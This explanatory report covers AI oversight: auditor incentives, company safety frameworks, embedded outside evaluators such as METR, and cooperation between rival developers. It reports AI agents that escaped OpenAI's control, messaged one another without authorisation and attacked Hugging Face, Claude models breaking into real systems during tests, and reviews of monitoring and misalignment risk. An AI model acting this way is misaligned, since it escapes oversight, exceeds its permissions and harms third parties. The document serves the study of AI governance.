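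An auditor that depends on its clients for income has a reason to please them. Suppose an auditor earns $20 million a year from a developer and finds a problem that would delay the developer's next model by three months. If the auditor reports the problem, the developer may hire someone else next year. If the auditor keeps quiet, it loses its licence only if the government learns of the problem and blames it.

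Clark and Hadfield study two failures of private oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work.

They draw more hopeful lessons from private certifiers of medical devices and from the approved bodies that regulate lawyers in the United Kingdom. But medical devices are a mixed example, because the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone.

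The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where many factories must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 factories and randomly selected 233 for a new system, leaving the others to choose and pay their auditors as before. The new system made four changes:

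- The experimenters randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors did not know in advance which ones.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The experimenters' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that they were making up numbers so that their clients would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

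Gujarat already certified its auditors and could remove those who cheated, so a licence alone was not enough. The experiment introduced assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The result is hard to apply to AI. A second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney and get a similar reading, but an IVO has to judge whether safeguards are adequate. If another expert disagrees, the IVO may have been lenient or may just have had a different opinion. The factories also cleaned up because they expected the regulator to punish serious violations. Honest reports would probably have less effect under the FRONTIER Act, since developers could ignore the recommendations without penalty.

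### How to reward a careful auditor

Honest auditors still need a reason to invest in better tests. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses game theory to model this problem. In the model, the government wants good auditing but cannot directly tell good auditors from bad ones. Auditors choose whether to invest in high-quality methods, developers choose whether to be safe, and both tend to copy whatever has worked for others.

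Bova and colleagues warn that paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch can destroy the market for good auditing. Suppose careful testing costs an auditor $2 million a year more than superficial testing, and the bounty is $10 million. Developers learn which auditors are careful, and they behave safely when one of those auditors tests them. The careful auditor then spends the extra $2 million, catches nobody and earns no bounty, so auditors stop investing in better tests. Developers can then cut corners without much risk.

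Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every auditor unless it finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. If the payment is $10 million and careful auditing costs an extra $2 million, a careful auditor keeps $8 million. A superficial auditor avoids the extra cost, but its clients cut corners. If the government has a 30% chance of discovering this, the superficial auditor can expect only $7 million.

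The result in this example depends on the government having more than a 20% chance of finding a failure. At 10%, the superficial auditor expects $9 million and does better than the careful one. The revocation rule in the FRONTIER Act resembles a vigilant incentive, because an IVO keeps its licence unless it misses something. But the government needs a way to discover what the IVO missed, preferably before a disaster reveals it.

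### Assignment, re-checks and ratings

Assigning auditors to developers removes the threat of losing a client and would need only a modest change to the FRONTIER Act. The bill already lets the Commerce Department charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. The department could collect audit fees in the same way and pay the auditors itself.

Assigning auditors to developers seems to sacrifice the competition that Clark and Hadfield want, since an auditor with guaranteed clients has less reason to improve. The government could restore competition by giving more work to the auditors that find the most real problems, so that they compete to satisfy the government instead of the developers. A developer might also object to an assigned auditor that inspects its rivals, because the auditor could leak the developer's secrets. But with so few qualified auditors, developers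 that choose freely may end up sharing one anyway.

Gujarat's random re-checks are harder to apply to AI because there are so few AI audits. Six developers with two reports each a year produce 12 reports. If three auditors share the work equally and the government re-checks a quarter of the reports, each auditor has about one report re-checked a year. Suppose a lax auditor misses a serious problem in 30% of its reports and a good one in 10%. After five years, the lax auditor has a 17% chance of a clean record, and the good one has a 41% chance of having failed at least one re-check.

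The government should therefore re-check every report, at least at first. The FRONTIER Act would let it order extra assessments at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. Re-checking every report would be expensive, and would roughly double the demand for auditors if each re-check were as thorough as the original. A cheaper method would be to give auditors a model with a planted hidden objective, or records containing a concealed security failure, and see whether they find it. The planted problems might be easier to find than real ones, but an auditor that missed them would clearly need to improve.

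Public ratings could use the results of both kinds of check, but they help only if somebody rewards a good rating. Developers might prefer a low-rated auditor unless the government inspected that auditor's clients more often. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a companion paper from the Gujarat group, suggests that auditors who did good work were rewarded even in the old, mostly corrupt market. They appeared to earn more than the others, although the estimates were imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. One explanation is that the regulator trusted the better auditors and left their clients alone.

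None of this gives auditors good evidence to work with. Germer's *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026), an opinion piece for accountants, argues that the FRONTIER Act lacks both truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Such records matter a great deal for AI agents, because if a company keeps only a summary of what thousands of agents did, even an incorruptible auditor cannot reconstruct what went wrong.

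### Whether enough auditors exist

Auditing a frontier developer takes people who understand how models behave, how to secure computers and how large companies overlook their own problems, and there are few such people. If each of the six companies in the White House accord needed 15 technical auditors, the total would be 90, equal to 15% of the technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount.

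Many of the experts qualified to carry out audits would otherwise be doing safety research, so compulsory audits could slow the invention of safety methods while speeding up their adoption. The trade-off is probably worth making where developers neglect existing safeguards, but less so if the experts spend their time checking paperwork. Audit fees should eventually draw more people into the field, but training them takes time, and developers can outbid most audit firms for the best of them.

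Strict independence rules would reduce the supply of auditors further, because the people who know where to look for problems have often worked at a frontier developer. A waiting period before they can audit their former employer might be better than excluding them altogether. The FRONTIER Act would also let an IVO hire specialist subcontractors while remaining responsible for their work, so an accounting firm could check a company's internal procedures and subcontract the biological or cybersecurity tests. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

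Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Extra staff would not solve this problem. AI can do some of the auditing, as it did in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but an auditor that uses a developer's model to examine that developer is relying on the system it is supposed to judge.

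Auditors could start with work that needs no new science. They could check whether a company's monitors cover all its training runs, whether agents under test can reach the internet, and whether warnings from staff reach the people who can stop a test. An auditor who asked about staff warnings in June 2026 might have learned about the messages between OpenAI's agents before the attack on Hugging Face.

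## Decisions inside AI companies

An auditor can discover that a warning never reached anyone with the authority to stop a test, but the company decides who has that authority. It also decides how much staff and computing power safety work gets, and when its researchers may study a new model.

These decisions depend on one another. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a new training method teaches models to cheat. It needs a model as strong as the one the company plans to release, because a weaker one may not cheat in the same way. If the experiment takes six weeks and the team gets the model two weeks before launch, the results will come a month after launch, and extra staff won't help much. If the team gets the model earlier but nobody has to act on the results, the company may launch the model whatever they show.

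Researchers outside an AI company usually wait longer for access to its new models than researchers inside it. In a reply reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic first had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. A university group without special access therefore couldn't start studying them until about four months after Anthropic first had them.

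### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the team reasoned that current alignment methods rely on human supervision, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore wanted to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, which could take over much of the work.

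OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly. If a company triples its computing power every year, 20% of what it has today will be about 2% of what it has in two years. Outsiders also had no way to check how much the team received.

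Developers have disclosed little about their safety spending since. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI risks, but he gave no percentage or sum. Outsiders such as Olson count employees instead because so little is disclosed. Companies treat their total computing power as a trade secret, but they could publish the percentage that goes to safety without revealing the total.

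### Who can delay a release

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board governs safety practices across OpenAI, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the committee, thinks developers should probably slow down now, though he speaks only for himself. Whether his view delays a launch depends on the committee's other members, and therefore on who appoints them.

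Anthropic gave part of this power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it designed to choose a majority of the company's directors. The trust's members own no shares in Anthropic. The trust also has a say over big advances in capabilities. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust could request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report, but had not done so.

A board's formal powers can be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board may hesitate to delay an important launch if it expects a similar revolt, especially when employees own shares whose value depends on the company's growth.

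Safety staff can also threaten to leave, but if they do leave, they lose their influence over later decisions. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major launches, resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson says that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that new rules will not work without a change of culture. The same week, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Whatever the reasons, the company lost people who knew its systems and would take time to replace.

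### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

With a safety framework, a company makes some of these decisions before a launch is at stake. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes the underlying rule as an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can still agree on the rule, because those who expect it never to arrive would expect the company to do little more than test for it.

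The primer's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The threshold is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model reaches it, the company must do two things:

- offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined person from getting such advice, and
- store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them.

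The weights matter because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A company that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

No company can test the threshold directly, since that would mean asking novices to build a weapon. The closest substitute is a laboratory trial in which novices, some with the model's help and some without, attempt harmless tasks that resemble the hardest steps. These trials are slow and expensive, so companies mostly start with written questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on the questions probably cannot replace an expert adviser. If it does well, it might be able to replace one or it might have memorised similar questions, so the company has to run a harder test or add the safeguards anyway.

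Companies also need a warning before a model reaches the threshold, because safeguards take time to build. If the safeguards take six months and the company trains a stronger model every three months, the warning has to come two models before the one that reaches the threshold.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the company's first model to trigger the stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic released the model with the safeguards the policy required.

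Anthropic delayed the general release of its first Mythos model. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* explains that the model could find unknown flaws in essentially all important software, so a public release would have helped attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that could use it to repair software. Amodei estimates that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by waiting until June for a general release. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety. It is weaker evidence that safety frameworks constrain developers, because Anthropic seems to have judged this particular model rather than followed a rule that required the delay.

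Anthropic has also loosened its framework. In the 2023 version, it promised to define the fourth safety level, including tests that would give early warning of it, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not contain those tests. A company spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

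Anthropic made a much bigger change in version 3.0, adopted in early 2026, when it dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Instead, it now publishes a safety roadmap and a risk report every three to six months, and requires approval from senior executives, the board and the trust for big advances in capabilities. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the result a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change any of it at any time.

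Amodei defends the changes as necessary flexibility, and there is a reasonable argument for this. Rivals may slow down only partly, as in Gan's model, so a company that promises to stop regardless of what they do may lose its lead without making the world much safer. But if a company can drop a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, rivals and the public have little reason to rely on it. A promise to stop if rivals also stop would avoid some of this problem, though it requires an agreement between the companies.

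OpenAI's framework has a different weakness. According to the Carnegie primer, the 2024 version allowed further development only of models whose risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, which ruled out the next level, "critical". In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that its safeguards were the company's strongest yet. The release would not necessarily have broken the 2024 rule, which applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. But public safety then depends on how well the safeguards work, which OpenAI also judges.

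### The race to the top

Amodei argues for having a safety-minded company at the frontier because it can change how its rivals behave. In this account of the "race to the top", other companies adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and Anthropic's detailed risk reports help the public hold the whole industry to account. Good practices also attract skilled employees and put pressure on rivals to match them.

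Amodei describes how the last of these works. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Suppose a practice costs $5 million a year, and a company without it loses four candidates a year who would each have been worth $2 million more than the people it hires instead. The company gains $3 million by adopting the practice. But if the practice also delays a launch at a cost of $500 million, the $8 million hiring benefit will not persuade the company to adopt it.

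Amodei acknowledges a tension in this strategy, because a leading company has more influence over the others but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing on both safety and capabilities, and drawing its rivals into both races. He considers this a bad trade because he believes the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low. He also points out that by Amodei's own account the strategy works from second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism, but has a smaller worry that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them, which would mislead the other companies.

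Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on competition. Anthropic's strategy of staying ahead gives it a safety reason to do what it would want to do commercially anyway, which makes it hard for anyone, including Anthropic, to tell when staying ahead is no longer worth the risk. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a rival that falls behind may also take more risks to catch up. These points do not show that the race to the top has no effect, and there is some evidence that practices spread between companies.

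The best example is the safety framework. Within a year of Anthropic's first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own, and sixteen companies had said they would write one. By February 2025, METR's list of published policies covered eight companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic's example was only one influence. METR promoted the idea from the start, the primer's author privately encouraged companies to adopt it, and governments discussed similar ideas at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023. The later frameworks also varied. Google DeepMind's first framework listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards without specifying which safeguard each capability required.

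Amodei's reply to his critics describes two Anthropic practices that did not spread so easily. The company blocks so many biology questions that biologists joke about it, and competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive models to them. It also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, including through other countries, and as far as Amodei knows it is still the only frontier developer to do so. Some people would dispute that this refusal is a safety measure. The pattern still fits the recruiting example, since rivals copied a document that took fairly little effort to write, but when a restriction lost Anthropic customers, they advertised that their own models lacked it.

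### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators

Embedded evaluators are a newer practice that may be spreading. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and its models' alignment. Amodei considers this essential for verifying any agreement to slow down. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI promised a similar approach.

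Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters describes three levels of access in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

| Level | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
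| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

At the third level, Anthropic can require METR to remove only information that falls into narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

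METR's team cannot see customer data or legally privileged information, and normally cannot see the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for other companies. For the same reason, METR's other staff cannot see the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on something else. Outside evaluators create some security risk. METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

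The companies did not offer this much freedom at first. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, mainly because both have intellectual property to protect.

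OpenAI had given outsiders deep access for shorter projects. Besides the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found several weaknesses. A short project can answer a specific question, but a permanent team is more likely to notice that a practice has lapsed or that staff have started to ignore a warning.

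Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish. Anthropic also chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Still, METR depends less on its clients than an ordinary auditor does. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, and METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months of 2026.

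Preparing records for outside review has already led Anthropic to discover an incident it had missed. After OpenAI's incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. While preparing records for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search to 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity.

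### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments well before it had a team inside the company. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and one by METR. METR (2026) later found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the text in response.

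The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), rates the risk from misalignment as "low". It argues that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses this argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Their agreement with Anthropic predated the October arrangement, so the company could have vetoed the review. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

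METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the report's internal version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

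The reasons for the rating matter more than the rating itself. If the models are safe because they are well aligned, stronger models trained in the same way might be safe too. But if the reason is that they are weak, the argument will stop holding as models improve, and the next report will need different evidence. Anthropic can therefore learn from METR's review which safety work is most urgent, even though METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

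METR had far more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic shared the private version of the report and extensive non-public data, and could redact non-public information. METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models that existed on 15 July, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

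Deeper access let METR include Anthropic's unreleased models in its analysis. It found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributes most of the increase to AI's contribution to the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

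The disagreement over the threshold also shows a problem with frameworks. "Dramatic acceleration" is much harder to measure than performance on a biology test, and Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research since the February report. An outside evaluator can say that a company has probably crossed a threshold but cannot make the company act. Readers also have to take some of METR's reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

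### When AI systems do the safety research

Faster AI research leaves less time for safety work. If capabilities advanced twice as fast while safety research continued at its old speed, safety researchers would get only half as much done before the next dangerous capability arrived.

AI can help with alignment research. By April 2026, according to Transformer, the best models could write the code for some alignment experiments from a description, with some human supervision. The Claude agents in Anthropic's study of automated researchers also devised their own methods. Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, hopes to build a model that is as good as people at this research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. Whether anyone could justify that trust is disputed.

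Anthropic's search for break-ins is a less ambitious example, but it shows how much work AI makes possible. A first scan reduced the 481 million records to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, a person would need about 380 years of full-time work to read them. With enough processors, the number of people the company can hire no longer limits how much of this work it can do.

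This makes the division of computing power more important than it was when OpenAI made its promise in 2023. Recruiting and training enough people to double a team of 50 researchers can take a year or more, whereas a company can double the number of its safety agents as soon as it reassigns the processors. Other work may lose little, since raising the safety share from 5% to 10% of all computing power doubles what safety research can use and takes only about 5% away from everything else.

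The gains from extra processors are limited, because people still have to choose the questions and check the answers. If checking takes a fifth of the time in a project and agents do the rest instantly, the project can go at most five times as fast. The need for human checking probably holds back safety research more than capabilities research. A computer can quickly test whether a new model writes better code, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether it is honest. Agents could therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research, even if a company divided its processors equally between the two.

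It also matters which models the safety researchers can use. Suppose the safety team gets 10% of the processors but has to run an older model, while the rest of the company uses an unreleased one that does twice as much research with the same computing power. The safety team then produces only about 5% of the company's automated research. A promise like OpenAI's would now have to cover access to the newest models as well as a share of current computing power. Embedded evaluators could check both if the company let them see its internal records.

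## Agreements between rival companies and the limits set by competition law

Anthropic can postpone its next model, but it cannot make Google or OpenAI wait too. Rival developers could agree to take the same precautions, so that none of them loses customers by being careful. US competition law, usually called antitrust law, makes some of these agreements risky and may forbid others.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) surveys the ways developers could cooperate, from warning each other about incidents to pausing development together. The more a company gives up by cooperating, the more it gains by cheating, and some kinds of cheating are very hard for rivals to detect.

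### Sharing information about threats

The Frontier Model Forum is the main association of rival developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it as a nonprofit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical guidance and runs the AI Safety Fund. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to tell each other about flaws in their models, attacks on them, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm.

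Companies have good reasons to exchange such warnings. Someone who gets past one model's safeguards will probably try the same trick on others, and a company rarely loses customers by warning a rival. If each of the six members discovers 20 different attacks a year, sharing lets all of them defend against 120. But a member that keeps its own 20 secret still learns about the other 100, and the other members may discover this only if a victim goes public or one of them traces the same attacker.

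Felstead notes that very little about the arrangement is public, which makes it hard to judge how well it works. The events of 2026 give reason for doubt. Anthropic searched its test records for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so apparently nothing the members had told each other before then had prompted it to look. OpenAI may have had little to share, since its leaders did not realise how much the agents' earlier messages mattered.

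Other industries have rules for this situation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to the standard scale nuclear operators use to classify incidents and the international health rules that require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. With a similar scale for AI, OpenAI's staff could have known in May that unauthorised messages between agents were worth reporting before they did any damage.

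### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. A rival is a useful tester because it has the necessary experts, different blind spots and a motive to look hard for problems. The tested company gets an inexpensive expert review but risks embarrassment.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but gave more false answers. Both companies learned something about their own choices that they might otherwise have missed.

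A company could cheat by supplying a better-behaved version of its model for testing. This was difficult in 2025 because any customer could repeat the tests on the public version. But Felstead considers the reliance on public models a shortcoming. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 95% of the agents that escaped OpenAI's control in July 2026 ran an internal research model, which an exchange limited to public models would not have covered.

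Companies could give each other unreleased models to test, then repeat some of the tests after release to check that the released model was the same one. This would reveal problems while there was still time to fix them. It would also show each company what its rival could soon sell, and perhaps when. Antitrust authorities do not like competitors to share such commercially sensitive information.

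### Joint research

Rivals can also pool researchers, methods and computing power. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, Christiano and Leike, developed a way to train AI systems on human preferences. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways that model rates highly. The researchers taught a simulated figure to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

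The method became one of the main ways to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. This made it a great success as alignment research, but it also made AI products much more useful and probably sped up the race. Companies are most willing to collaborate on research like this, which they all expect to profit from.

Joint research would add more in areas that single companies neglect, such as multi-agent safety, because no company can properly study its rivals' systems alone. Partners would soon notice if one of them failed to send the promised staff or processors, but would find it much harder to tell if it had withheld its best idea.

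### Common standards

A common standard specifies what every company must do, such as which tests to run before a release. Companies may accept a standard that none of them would adopt alone. In the earlier example of a $100 million safety programme, the delay added another $100 million in expected costs because a rival might win the market first. If every rival accepts the same delay, most of that added cost disappears.

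Auditors can detect cheating if the standard is precise enough. Safety frameworks cannot replace such a standard because each company sets its own thresholds, which makes it hard for auditors to compare companies.

Mengesha thinks companies resist precise commitments because vagueness leaves them room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems. Each plan would state what would trigger action and what the organisation would then do. A company might also deposit money that it would lose if it failed to follow its plan. The companies would not have to agree on anything, but each would know what to expect from the others.

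### Agreed limits on pace

The strongest form of cooperation is an agreement to slow down. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett called coordinated pausing, which works as follows:

1. Evaluators test each company's models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models too.
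4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and develop safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Each company would agree to pause because its rivals would pause with it. But a company that secretly kept training could gain a lead of months. Agreements could limit computing power, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Computing power is the easiest of these for outsiders to observe, since large data centres need a lot of chips and electricity. However, if training became three times as efficient in a year, a company could stay within its computing limit and still make rapid progress. Checking how much AI contributes to research requires somebody inside the company, such as an embedded evaluator.

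Companies must also agree on what they are trying to avoid. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money to prevent a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much was enough, even though they understood the stakes. AI developers similarly don't know which capability would be too dangerous, and they disagree about how close it is.

No group of frontier developers has publicly tried such an agreement. The closest thing is OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, "value-aligned" project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. But Felstead points out that the Charter does not define such a project or how close it must be. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both call themselves safety-conscious and build models about as strong as OpenAI's, yet OpenAI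 still competes with them.

Companies have slowed down individually. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. A rival that did not also wait could gain that time on Anthropic.

### From the July letter to the White House Accord

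On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. He wanted the industry to provide most of the money because skilled staff and large-scale tests are expensive.

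On 12 September Amodei published a plan with three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators access to its systems and staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

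Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Under the second, in Holland & Knight's example, a model that can break into software at a certain rate might have to pass set alignment tests before its developer can continue. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Hassabis backed the call for a slowdown the same day.

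Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Hassabis's proposal, and the companies modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight of their planned standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then went ahead without the government. The body would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports,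 and certify outside auditors.

The authority had apparently not opened by early December. The Information's original report of 24 September, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, gave the companies' target for opening it as the end of the year or early 2027. Reports that the companies are "creating" the authority describe this plan rather than a working organisation.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four commitments. Each company should have

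- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways,
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed,
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too, and
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

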